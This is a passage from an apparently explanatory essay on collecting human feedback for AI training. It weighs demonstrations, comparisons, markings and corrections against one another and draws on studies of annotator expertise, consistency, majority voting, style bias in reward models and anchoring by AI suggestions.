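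Another way to help is to ask for easier demonstrations first. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025), 26 people with varying experience of machine learning used a joystick to push a simulated cube around an obstacle. When the robot requested help wherever it was most uncertain, the median participant failed 11 times while recording ten successful demonstrations. When the requests went from easy to hard, the median fell to five failures, and participants spent less than half as much time. Even with the easier order, the median participant failed once for every two successes, and many participants blamed the joystick.

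### Getting some use out of weak demonstrations

A developer who has collected demonstrations of mixed quality can try to remove the bad ones. The crudest way is to filter by length, since poor operators tend to be slow, but a demonstration of normal length may still contain a bad moment. *RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a small set of trusted demonstrations. For each moment in a doubtful demonstration, the method checks whether training on it would change the robot in the same direction as training on trusted examples of similar moments. It then drops the demonstrations that score worst. In four simulated tasks, the score ranked a proficient demonstration above a poor one about 88% of the time. On physical robots, where the data included non-experts' errors, filtering raised the average success rate from 35% to 67.5%.

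Other methods keep all the demonstrations but give some people's more weight. Guo and colleagues cite one by Beliaev and colleagues (2022) that estimates each demonstrator's expertise while the robot learns. This amounts to giving each person their own β for demonstrating, so a clumsy operator's actions count for less. But without a trusted reference, such a method can estimate expertise only from patterns in the demonstrations. If eight of ten physicians hurry their replies and leave out the same warning, the two careful ones may look unreliable.

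Weak demonstrations can also be used to generate training data. *MimicGen* (2023) presents a system that generates many new demonstrations by adapting a few human ones to new scenes. The researchers gave it ten demonstrations each from operators in robomimic's different grades. Robots trained on the generated data had success rates within 14 percentage points of one another, and on some versions of the task the rates did not differ. The operators had to show a workable way of doing the task, but how smoothly they did it mattered much less.

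Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations only as a starting point and left the details to comparisons. Their system, DemPref, infers from a demonstration roughly what the person cares about, such as reaching a goal or avoiding an obstacle, rather than copying her movements. It then refines this estimate by asking her to choose between movements. In simulation, ten comparisons after one demonstration taught the system as much as 20 to 35 comparisons without one. Starting from three demonstrations instead of one helped on two tasks, driving and landing a spacecraft. On the third, reaching with a robot arm, good demonstrations are harder to give, and the extra ones slowed learning.

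The researchers then asked 15 people to train a physical robot arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, which the person gave by steering the arm from a keyboard, and the other learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that both systems learned about equally well from a simulated person.

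The results differed with real people. Participants judged that the robot trained with DemPref did the task better and preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for both). Several said they had struggled to control the arm. But they did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), partly because they had to wait about 45 seconds for each comparison. One also found it hard to tell what the movements being compared were meant to show.

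The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from poor demonstrations. The system that relied on demonstrations alone often gave too much weight to avoiding the block, and in one test layout, where the block was closer, the robot sometimes didn't reach for the goal. Something other than clumsy steering may have caused this.

Ranking makes a weak demonstration more useful. In a further simulation, Palan and colleagues had the simulated person rank her own demonstration against two new movements, then rank the winner against two more, and so on. This helped most when the original demonstration was bad. On the driving task, ten rounds of ranking were as informative as about 20 rounds of the ordinary method if the demonstration was good, and as informative as far more than 25 if it was bad. The same reasoning applies to mediocre written replies. Imitating them gives a mediocre chatbot,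 but ranking them shows what makes one reply better than another, and training can then produce replies better than any of them.

### Llama 2's case against written demonstrations

Meta's researchers made a similar argument about text in the discussion section of *Llama 2* (2023). Many of them had at first preferred written demonstrations because each one carries more information than a comparison, but they changed their minds. They argued that even proficient annotators write very differently from one another, and that a model that imitates them learns the whole range, including the worst answers. The model's performance is also "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". In their view, people vary less when they compare two answers, and the model quickly learns to avoid the bad ones.

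*Llama 2* says only that annotators are "arguably" more consistent when comparing, and it gives no figures for the same people doing both jobs. A chart in the paper shows the model's worst answers disappearing as training on comparisons continued, which fits the argument but does not test the annotators. The claim about the cap has somewhat better support, since people preferred the summaries of OpenAI's comparison-trained models to the human-written ones in the dataset, as the previous section described. However, the cap may be looser than *Llama 2* suggests, because a developer can filter out the worst writing before training on it.

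Meta kept collecting written demonstrations for Llama 3, a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of training, each with new demonstrations and comparisons. Meta also used answers generated by its latest models and asked annotators to improve the answer they had just preferred. An annotator who starts from the better of two drafts can add what she knows without having to write as fluently as the model from scratch. This is one developer's practice from 2024, so it shows where human writing could still be useful but doesn't settle how much of it developers should buy.

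### The demonstrator has to be better than the system

Training a system to imitate a demonstrator brings its performance closer to hers. This helps if she does the task better than the system already does, and otherwise does harm, however competent she is by human standards. The inexperienced operators' demonstrations in robomimic were useful because a robot with little training performs worse than they do. A generalist's reply to the patient on lisinopril might have improved a chatbot in 2020, but it may make a chatbot worse if the chatbot can already write draft B.

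The skill needed to write a useful demonstration rises as the model improves. Suppose an annotator writes 100 replies, of which 30 are better than what the model would have written and 70 are worse. Training on all 100 would teach the model the worse replies too. The developer could have someone compare each reply with the model's and keep only the better ones, but that person must be able to tell which is better, and the annotator has to write more than three replies for each one kept. If the model improves until only 5 in 100 of the same annotator's replies are better, the annotator has to write 20 for each one kept.

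Developers can respond by asking for human work only where the system is weak. As Llama 3 improved, Meta gave annotators harder prompts in the areas where the model lagged. People do something similar in robotics when they take over from a robot partway through a task. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience intervened this way over three rounds of training. The share of the work they had to do themselves fell for all three, from 34.6% to 19.9% for the one who had intervened most.

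Harder questions usually need more expert demonstrators, and even experts may not beat the model on every question. GDPval, a benchmark that compares professionals' work with models' outputs, and studies of physicians' written answers can help show how often experts still do better. An expert who writes a worse answer than the model may still be able to correct the model's answer. For example, a physician's reply may be stiffer and less complete than the chatbot's, yet she may be the only person to notice that the chatbot has the dose wrong. The developer should then ask her to fix the dose instead of writing the whole reply.

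## How much less reliable are non-experts' comparisons?

*Llama 2* argues for comparisons on the assumption that people who write unevenly still judge fairly consistently. That is little evidence about people who lack expertise, whom a developer would be paying to choose between drafts A and B. The most direct way to measure the gap in reliability is to give the same pairs to people with different amounts of training.

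### Trained annotators and the public on the same pairs

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, had two groups judge 209 pairs of chatbot answers on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group was highly educated in-house annotators who had been through several rounds of training, and the other was members of the general public. For each pair, they chose the better answer or rated the two equally good.

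The public rarely contradicted the trained annotators. The two groups gave the same label on 70% of pairs and opposite labels on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other called a tie, so most disagreements were about whether there was a difference worth reporting. Setting ties aside, Yan and colleagues report 77% agreement and 6.5% opposite labels. Those figures don't add up to 100%, so the subset must still include pairs on which only one group picked a winner. When both groups picked one, they apparently picked the same one about 92% of the time (77 out of 83.5).

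This is encouraging, but the in-house annotators the paper calls experts were trained generalists, so the result may not carry over to physicians or lawyers. Yan and colleagues also don't report how often two in-house annotators agreed, so some of the 30% may be ordinary variation between people rather than an effect of training.

Disagreement between the groups also doesn't show which one was right. The team had GPT-4 label 85 hand-picked pairs, focusing on those that had divided the groups. Its labels matched the trained annotators' on 64% of the pairs and the public's on 44%. That favours the trained annotators if GPT-4 was a good judge, but its preferences may just have been closer to theirs.

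In some tasks the gap has no practical effect. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot to find its way between rooms, using people's judgments of which of two positions was closer to the goal. They repeated the training with four sources of feedback: 66 crowd workers, 29 people recruited through a university mailing list who mostly worked in computer science or robotics, one novice, and one expert who knew the project well. The robot performed no worse when it learned from the non-experts.

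However, judging which position is closer takes no knowledge of robotics, and the researchers had screened the crowd with four control questions whose answers were known. They excluded 12 of the original 78 workers for doing too badly. The system was also unusually tolerant of mistakes. It used the comparisons only to choose which places to explore from and learned how to move from its own experience, so a wrong answer wasted some exploration. In chatbot training, a wrong answer goes into the reward model, which may then reward the same mistake many times.

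### Crowd and professional ratings of translations

Translations are harder for non-experts to compare, because a fluent sentence can be a wrong translation. For years machine translation's main annual competition, WMT, relied on crowd workers and researchers to rate the entries. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that crowd workers supplied two thirds of the judgements in 2019, and that fewer than half of those came from workers who had passed quality control.

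Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had the 2020 entries rated again. For each of two language directions, they used ten sets of translations, two or three by humans and the rest by machines. Crowd workers and professional translators scored them on the same scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found and graded its severity. Although these are ratings rather than comparisons, averaging them ranks the ten sets, which implies a comparison of every pair.

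The crowd and the professionals using the same scale put 42 of the 45 possible pairs in the same order for English to German translation. For Chinese to English, they agreed on only 27 of 44 pairs, leaving out one that the professionals scored equally. That is 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The table shows the four Chinese to English translations whose ranks differed most between the crowd and the professionals, and one English to German human translation that linguists had paraphrased. Rank 1 is best and 10 is worst.

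| Translation | Crowd scores | Professional scores | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, machine system THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Chinese to English, second human version | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese to English, machine system THUNLP | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| English to German, paraphrased human version | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Noise probably explains part of the reshuffling, because the crowd's average scores for Chinese to English all fell between 4.83 and 5.11, and each segment had one crowd rating compared with three professional ones. But noise does not explain why the crowd gave nearly everything a high score. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an earlier study covering 11 languages in which crowd workers were similarly lenient. They scored machine translations higher than professionals did in every language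 pair, apparently because they missed subtle faults.

The rankings of the paraphrased German version are the clearest sign of bias. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could while keeping it correct. The crowd ranked it below two machine systems, while the professionals ranked it above all the machine systems. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. The competition's own German raters, a mix of researchers and translators, showed the same preference and ranked the paraphrase last.

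Later work makes the contrast less clear, partly because professionals don't agree very well with each other either. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) found a kappa of about 0.21 for the professionals' error marking on the 2020 German data, and between 0.26 and 0.54 for its own annotators. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), which covers 70 language pairs, human annotators again struggled with detailed error marking, especially in low-resource languages.

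Some of that difficulty came from the labelling scheme. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) presents a simpler procedure in which people highlight errors, grade their severity and then score the whole translation, without sorting the errors into types. Annotators agreed with each other more than under the full scheme, and they didn't need training in its categories.

How closely people read may matter as much as what they know. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compares human and machine translations of 15 recent novels. Readers could not reliably tell them apart. They preferred the human versions slightly when reading for immersion and significantly when reading closely. They also often preferred whichever version they believed was human, another shared preference unrelated to quality.

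### Why specialists' agreement can look better than it is

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports kappas of about 0.89 for specialists, which looks remarkable next to the 0.2 to 0.5 for translation. The figures come from more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers that the chip company NVIDIA released as training data. Over 6,400 people took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree to compare answers to science and mathematics questions, work experience as software engineers to compare programming answers, and fluency in the language to compare answers in other languages. The requirements for general questions were lower.

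Three to five people independently rated each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use language models. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a disagreement between opposite extremes counts far more than one between neighbouring ratings.

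| Questions | Requirement for annotators | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| General | Lower bar | 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | Relevant degree | 0.894 |
| Programming | Software engineering experience | 0.897 |
| Other languages | Fluency | 0.857 |

Agreement was as high among the annotators with the lowest entry requirements as among the scientists and engineers. Either expertise added little, or the specialists' questions were harder and required expertise to reach the same level of agreement. Each group labelled only its own questions, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

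The kappas also cover only the data left after filtering. Wang and colleagues first dropped every pair for which anyone said neither answer was valid. For each remaining pair, they kept only the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3.

A filter like this can produce a high kappa even from random labels. If three people chose among the six steps at random, their weighted kappa would be zero. About 28% of the pairs would pass the two-point limit by luck, though, and the weighted kappa on those pairs would be about 0.83. With five people guessing, more pairs would pass, because the filter can keep the three closest labels. NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not guessing, since reward models trained on their labels beat the previous best by about ten points on two benchmarks. But a kappa of 0.89 after filtering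 is very weak evidence of how often specialists agree before filtering. The share of pairs that failed the filter would be a better guide.

Dropping outliers is also risky when knowledge is unevenly spread. If four of five annotators prefer the friendly draft A and the fifth rejects it because they know how ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril, the filter removes the only correct label.

### How often people repeat their own choices

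Some of the disagreement between people arises because individuals are inconsistent in their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called an answer much better, compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better.

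Lack of expertise can't explain this, since nobody knows better than the participants which answer to their own question they prefer. Someone who picks her usual favourite 80% of the time will make the same choice twice 68% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect model of her preferences could predict no more than 80% of her choices. The repeat rate was measured on only ten people and 75 pairs, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

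Strong preferences were more stable, as the formula with β would predict if a strong preference means a wide gap in quality. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs with strong preferences. Meta similarly kept only the comparisons with the two strongest grades of preference when training Llama 3.

Other judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But different annotators agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Annotators seem to have had stable but different standards, and repeating questions to the same person would not have revealed the differences.

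How an annotator reads can help identify unstable choices. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of answers before choosing. Annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others, while those who re-read were more likely to agree. A developer could seek another opinion on pairs where the annotator switched repeatedly.

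Inconsistent annotators can bias results as well as add noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed data in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two prompts about sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in wording. Annotators who were less consistent than the median also rated harm about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

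Some of this may be mechanical, because a person who answers at random on that scale averages about 50, which lowers the average rating of any prompt that careful people place near 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so developers would have to find inconsistent annotators by repeating questions rather than by setting hiring criteria. Whether removing them improves reward models is still an open question.

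### What majority voting does to each kind of error

Suppose each annotator independently picks the better draft with probability p. The chance that a majority of n annotators is right is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For three voters at 65%, either all three are right (0.27) or exactly two are (0.44), which comes to 72%. The same formula works against the developer if annotators are wrong more often than right.

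| Voters | Each right 65% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% |
| 3 | 72% | 43% |
| 5 | 76% | 41% |
| 7 | 80% | 39% |
| 11 | 85% | 37% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 16% |

Generalists who are right 65% of the time may not produce the results in the middle column, because that average can combine easy pairs with pairs that mislead nearly everyone. Suppose that on two thirds of the pairs any careful reader can see the better draft, and generalists get 90% of those right. The other third depend on a fact most of them don't know, such as the ibuprofen interaction, and they get only 15% of those right, which brings their overall accuracy to 65%.

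Seven of these generalists voting together would get almost every easy pair right but only about 1% of the misleading ones, for a total of 67% rather than 80%. A hundred would do no better, and a single specialist who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of pair would beat any number of them. Most of the generalists would also agree on the wrong answer to the misleading pairs, so a filter that keeps only pairs with strong agreement would keep most of these mistakes.

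High reproducibility does not rule this out. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured which ad placements in chatbot answers people prefer. Random halves of the data gave nearly identical results, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 under two conditions. That agreement shows only that individual noise had mostly cancelled out.

### Testing for a shared attraction to style

A developer can find out which kind of error her generalists make by having seven of them label each pair in a sample where trusted experts have established the better answer. If individual generalists are right 65% of the time and the majority is right close to 80% of the time, the errors are mostly independent and more votes are worth buying. If the majority is right only 67% of the time, the errors are mostly shared. About 300 pairs would be enough to tell these results apart.

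The errors non-experts are most likely to share come from features that anyone can see. Length misled some of OpenAI's annotators and the novices who judged calculus answers. Ease of checking seems to have misled the translation crowd. Fluency and confidence may mislead non-experts too, because someone who can't assess the medicine in draft A can still tell that it reads smoothly and sounds confident. None of the studies above varied how confident the answers sounded, so the effect of confidence needs a direct test.

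RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, has a design that would also work for testing people. It pairs a correct answer with a nearly identical one that contains a small error, then varies the style of each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the strongest open reward models of 2024 chose the correct answer 72% of the time when the styles matched, and 42% of the time when the wrong answer had the better style. In the second case it did worse than chance, as the misled voters did. Much of the data behind such models was labelled by language models as well as by people, so the result doesn't show that the model learned the bias from laypeople.

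Giving the same pairs to generalists and specialists would show whether expertise protects against being misled by style. If only the generalists' accuracy falls sharply when the wrong answer has the better style, the developer should pay for specialists on the pairs where style and content might conflict. If both groups' accuracy falls sharply, specialists would help little, and it would make more sense to rewrite the answers to a similar length and tone before anyone compares them.

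### Answers that someone can check

Generalists can sometimes make up for missing knowledge by looking things up. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI built their training data with fewer than 20 trained annotators. The annotators had to use a search engine to check facts, and they had a language model run code and verify the result. They could also consult language models on other tasks, as long as they made the final decision themselves.

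The researchers then labelled the same pairs again in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels. They reported agreement separately for pairs with a fairly clear answer and pairs where the choice depends on taste.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
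| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models did better than unaided people when they had human guidance and worse when they worked alone. Liu and colleagues say that language models were more reliable than their annotators on mathematics and programming, because the annotators were not experts in every topic, but they do not give separate agreement figures for those subjects. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger at both. The comparison also favours methods similar to the one used to make the original labels, which annotators produced with the help of search engines and language models.

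The effect on training is better evidence that tools helped. The same annotators filtered three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their filtering raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, from 71.0. Adding a description of each task and what a good answer needed raised it by 1.1 points, and the full procedure with search engines and language models raised it by 3.2. In a separate experiment, filtering by language models alone gained only 0.1 points.

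A generalist comparing drafts A and B could likewise search for "lisinopril ibuprofen" and find the warning in seconds. But someone who is sure that ibuprofen is harmless won't think to search. This is a good reason to require searches for factual questions, as Skywork did, rather than leave the decision to the annotator.

Tools help much less when there is no fact to check. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested several of Skywork's reward models on its participants' strong preferences. On average, the models correctly predicted 58.8% of the choices, close to the score from always guessing the more common answer. The participants were the only experts on what they wanted, and even they changed their minds about a quarter of the time after calling one answer much better.

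## Which skills does a correction need?

A generalist who searches for "lisinopril ibuprofen" can choose draft B over draft A within seconds. Correcting draft A is harder because she no longer has draft B on the screen to prompt that search. She has to notice that something is wrong with a warm, fluent reply, find the faulty part, and fix it.

To notice the error, an annotator has to know the fact about the two drugs or have enough doubt to look it up. Locating an error is easy in a four-sentence reply but hard in a long contract, where she may know that something is wrong well before she finds it. To repair the error, she needs the correct answer and the ability to phrase it so that it fits the rest of the reply.

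A correction usually takes more skill than a comparison, because an annotator can choose the better draft after spotting only one of several faults in the other, but has to spot them all to correct it. If a draft has four faults and she has an 80% chance of spotting each, she will almost certainly spot at least one but will spot all four only 41% of the time. A correction takes less skill than a demonstration because the draft already has a structure, a tone and most of the facts. Someone who would struggle to write a kind, clear reply from scratch can still replace one bad sentence.

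Two people who are equally poor at correcting may be failing at different steps. The chance that an annotator fixes a fault is the chance that she notices it, times the chance that she then locates it, times the chance that she then repairs it well. Here are two invented annotators working on draft A:

| Annotator | Notices | Locates | Repairs | Fixes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist who writes well | 30% | 90% | 90% | 24% |
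| Pharmacologist who writes badly | 95% | 95% | 60% | 54% |

A developer who sees only the last column can't tell that the generalist needs information and the pharmacologist needs an editor.

### What repairing adds to marking

An annotator who marks a text finds its faults but doesn't repair them, so comparing marking with correcting shows what the repair adds. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) compared the two methods on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. They recruited ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting and two of computational linguistics. Each participant corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for each of a final 100. They also labelled 15 extra sentences repeatedly so that the researchers could measure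 agreement. Participants were told not to use dictionaries or translation tools.

| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Sentences left untouched | 26.2% | 0.3% |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Agreement with own earlier labels (alpha) | 0.52 | 0.82 |

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people, talks and sentence lengths estimated the difference at 42 seconds, which would mean roughly 10 seconds to mark a sentence and 50 to correct it. Correcting also took about twenty times as many clicks and keystrokes. These differences are large, but smaller than the "several orders of magnitude" claimed in the paper's conclusion.

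The participants left about a quarter of the sentences unmarked when marking, but almost none unchanged when correcting. The translations were of similar quality in both sets, so the participants must have applied different standards to the two tasks. They also changed more than twice as many words as they marked. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so tiredness may have reduced the marking a little, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

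The researchers were surprised that people agreed more when correcting sentences than when marking words. They calculated agreement from the share of words each person had marked or changed in a sentence, so it shows whether people agreed on how bad a sentence was, even if they changed different words. Correcting probably led to higher agreement because people who mark words must decide how bad a word has to be before it counts, while someone correcting a sentence only has to keep editing until she would accept it. People who all rewrite too much may also agree quite well.

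Given the choice, the participants marked 62% of the sentences, although six of the ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. Their most common policy was to correct when a word was missing or the order was wrong, and to mark when a word was wrong and replacing it would take more effort. Marking therefore suits someone who can see that a word is wrong but can't think of a better one. It doesn't work for omissions, because an annotator can't highlight a word that isn't there. In draft A, she could highlight the line that recommends ibuprofen, but not the missing warning about the kidneys.

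### What the translation system learned from each

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the translation system further on the participants' labels. The system learned to imitate the corrected sentences. Training on markings made the unmarked words in its own output more likely and the marked words less likely. They tested each version on new sentences against independent human translations. In the table, TER is roughly the percentage of words somebody would have to change to match the human translation, so lower is better. METEOR measures overlap with the human translation and gives credit for close variants of a word, so higher is better.

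| Further training | TER | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 42.7 |
| 1,035 corrected sentences | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| One fifth of the corrected sentences | 57.9 | 44.2 |
| 1,042 marked sentences | 57.4 | 44.2 |
| Sentences with words marked at random | 58.1 | 43.5 |

Training on the markings improved the system about as much as training on the full set of corrections, which had taken five times as long to collect. Compared with one fifth of the corrections, which took about the same effort, the markings did slightly better on TER and equally well on METEOR. Their advantage appeared once the annotators had worked for about five and a half hours in total.

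All of these gains are small, and random marks produced nearly half of the improvement in TER, so people's judgement accounts for only part of it. Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each version with the original system's. Leaving out identical translations, they preferred the new translation 49% of the time after training on corrections and judged it worse 35% of the time. After training on markings, the figures were 43% and 36%. The system was much weaker than today's, which make fewer clumsy mistakes, so marks on wrong words may now help less.

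### Why visible slips get fixed and errors of meaning survive

Kreutzer and colleagues read the corrections and found two opposite problems. The first was over-editing, in which people changed wording that was already fine. For "It was a thick forest", the system had written "Es war ein dicker Wald", using a word for "thick" that Germans don't use for forests. The editor replaced that word with the right one, but also changed "Es war" ("It was") to a stiffer phrase with the same meaning. A system that imitates this correction learns both the useful change and the pointless one.

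The second problem was that editors left mistakes of meaning in place, which the researchers compare to the children's game of telephone. One talk mentioned a program called cadnano. The system wrote "Caboano", and the editor left it. Noticing this took no knowledge of software, because the right name was in the English sentence on the screen. In another talk sentence, a speaker looked at "the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the present-day ocean, but the system took "today" to mean when the speaker was looking. The editor chose a better verb but didn't fix the meaning, so the edited sentence said that the scientist studies the chemistry of the seas every day.

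Any German reader can spot clumsy German, but noticing a wrong name in a smooth sentence requires checking the original. Kreutzer and colleagues report that such mistakes survived when the same sentence needed more obvious repairs elsewhere. An editor of draft A might likewise trim a repeated phrase, fix a comma and think she had done her job, but miss the ibuprofen recommendation because it reads well.

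Editors also cannot correct errors that they lack the information to notice. The participants saw neither the video nor the full transcript, so they could not tell that "a nomadic artist" was a woman, and German grammar requires a translator to show the artist's gender. Similarly, an annotator who corrects a reply to a patient without seeing her medication list cannot catch errors that conflict with it.

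A second human editor may not help much. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) compares people and a language model as editors of translations. People changed human translations less than machine ones, perhaps because they overlook errors that follow a familiar pattern. When a person had already edited a translation, the model removed more of the remaining major errors than a second person did.

Corrections also stay close to the draft. *StalePO* (2026) examines 24,220 English-to-Hindi translations that editors had produced by correcting an old system's output. On average, the corrected versions were at a TER of 0.426 from the old system's output and 0.517 from a newer language model's output. The editors had changed a great deal but were still working within the old system's sentences. A developer who tests systems against such corrections will mark down a better system for departing from them, as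 the researchers found when their best translations scored worse.

A developer can also use each correction as a comparison in which the edited text is preferred to the original draft, as Misra and colleagues point out. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) got their best translation results by training a model first to imitate the corrections and then on these pairs. Such a pair is sound when the editor fixed a real fault, but if she only swapped one acceptable phrase for another, the pair trains the model to treat a good phrase as a mistake.

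### When the repair is the hard part

Editors of translations mostly failed because they didn't notice errors, but in literary prose, fixing a problem is harder than noticing it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired 18 writers with graduate training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by three language models from 2024. The writers could select any passage, rewrite it and say what was wrong with it, for example that it was a cliché or explained too much. They made 8,035 edits, about three quarters of which replaced a passage with one of similar length.

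Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing where they came from. One version was the model's original, one had been edited by a writer, and one had been edited by a model. Three writers ranked each set, and none judged a paragraph they had worked on before. They ranked the writer's version first 65% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and the original last 60% of the time. The judges came from the same small group as the editors, so their shared taste may have helped the writers' versions, and readers without that training might have ranked them differently.

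For half of the sets, the model rewrote passages that a writer had marked as faulty, and for the other half it had to find the faulty passages itself. Its versions had the same average rank, 1.99, in both cases. Being told where the problems were didn't help, so the model's rewriting held it back. Newer models may rewrite better.

The writers only partly agreed about where the problems were. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, about 57% of the text that one selected was also selected by another. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about six. Chakrabarty and colleagues welcome this variety because it keeps the edited prose from all sounding alike, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants to treat every unedited passage as approved.

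An expert may also stop correcting a draft and write her own answer. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a trial in which 100 clinicians in 14 specialties could start from a machine-written draft when answering patients. Over 16 weeks they sent 919 messages and began from the draft in 58% of them. They kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in fewer than half of those, or about a quarter of all messages. One draft included an instruction to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample. In the reply, the clinician wrote four weeks, offered sympathy and explained what would happen if the result was high.

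Replies like that one are closer to demonstrations than to corrections, and writing them takes a demonstrator's skill. The trial's figures don't show whether the drafts were poor or the clinicians just preferred their own words. A developer who collects such replies should find out which, because training on them would treat everything the clinician left out as a fault.

### How a suggested answer steers the person checking it

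A draft may also make its own mistakes harder to notice, because the annotator reads it before forming her own view. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested it with 410 crowd workers, who read excerpts from community conversations and picked labels for their themes. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about vaccination and health in New York and 20 possible labels, and five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw only the excerpt, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

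Without suggestions, a majority of the workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. One label, for people who had based their vaccine decision on data, was used 19 times with suggestions instead of 4. The suggestions didn't save time, as workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

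The suggestions made these labels less independent, though nobody can say for certain that they made them worse, because the labels are matters of interpretation. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, which would look like better agreement to a developer who didn't know the cause. GPT-4 also appeared much more accurate when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels it had influenced. Its average F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

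Medical training protects people against some of this. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied 18 people they call clinicians, four of them medical graduates and the rest third- or fourth-year students. The participants had to find every medical term in a set of hospital notes and match it to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts, for example matching "carbo" to the cancer drug carboplatin.

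In the first experiment, participants highlighted a term themselves and then saw ten suggested entries. They searched for another entry only 17% of the time when the right one was listed, but more than 80% of the time on difficult terms, where it was missing. So they could usually tell when the software had failed. They did worse when the researchers secretly removed right entries that the software would normally have found. They searched less often for these terms than for the difficult ones, and labelled only 53% of them correctly, compared with about 76% for participants who had the full list or no list.

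In the second experiment, the software had already highlighted and labelled many of the terms, and the participants could accept, change or delete each label. Their main failures were these:

- The typical participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels without changing them. Ten people let the software label a patient's persistent cough as "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance.
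- Participants who saw highlights in the wrong places, such as on the word "sister", kept a third of them.
- Of the terms that the software had not highlighted, the typical participant found 58%. The typical participant who worked without any highlights found 74%.

Only three people worked without highlights, so the last comparison is weak evidence on its own. Comparing people's results with their own from the first experiment is a better test. The share of these terms that people found fell by 12 percentage points among those who received highlights and rose by 4 points among those who didn't.

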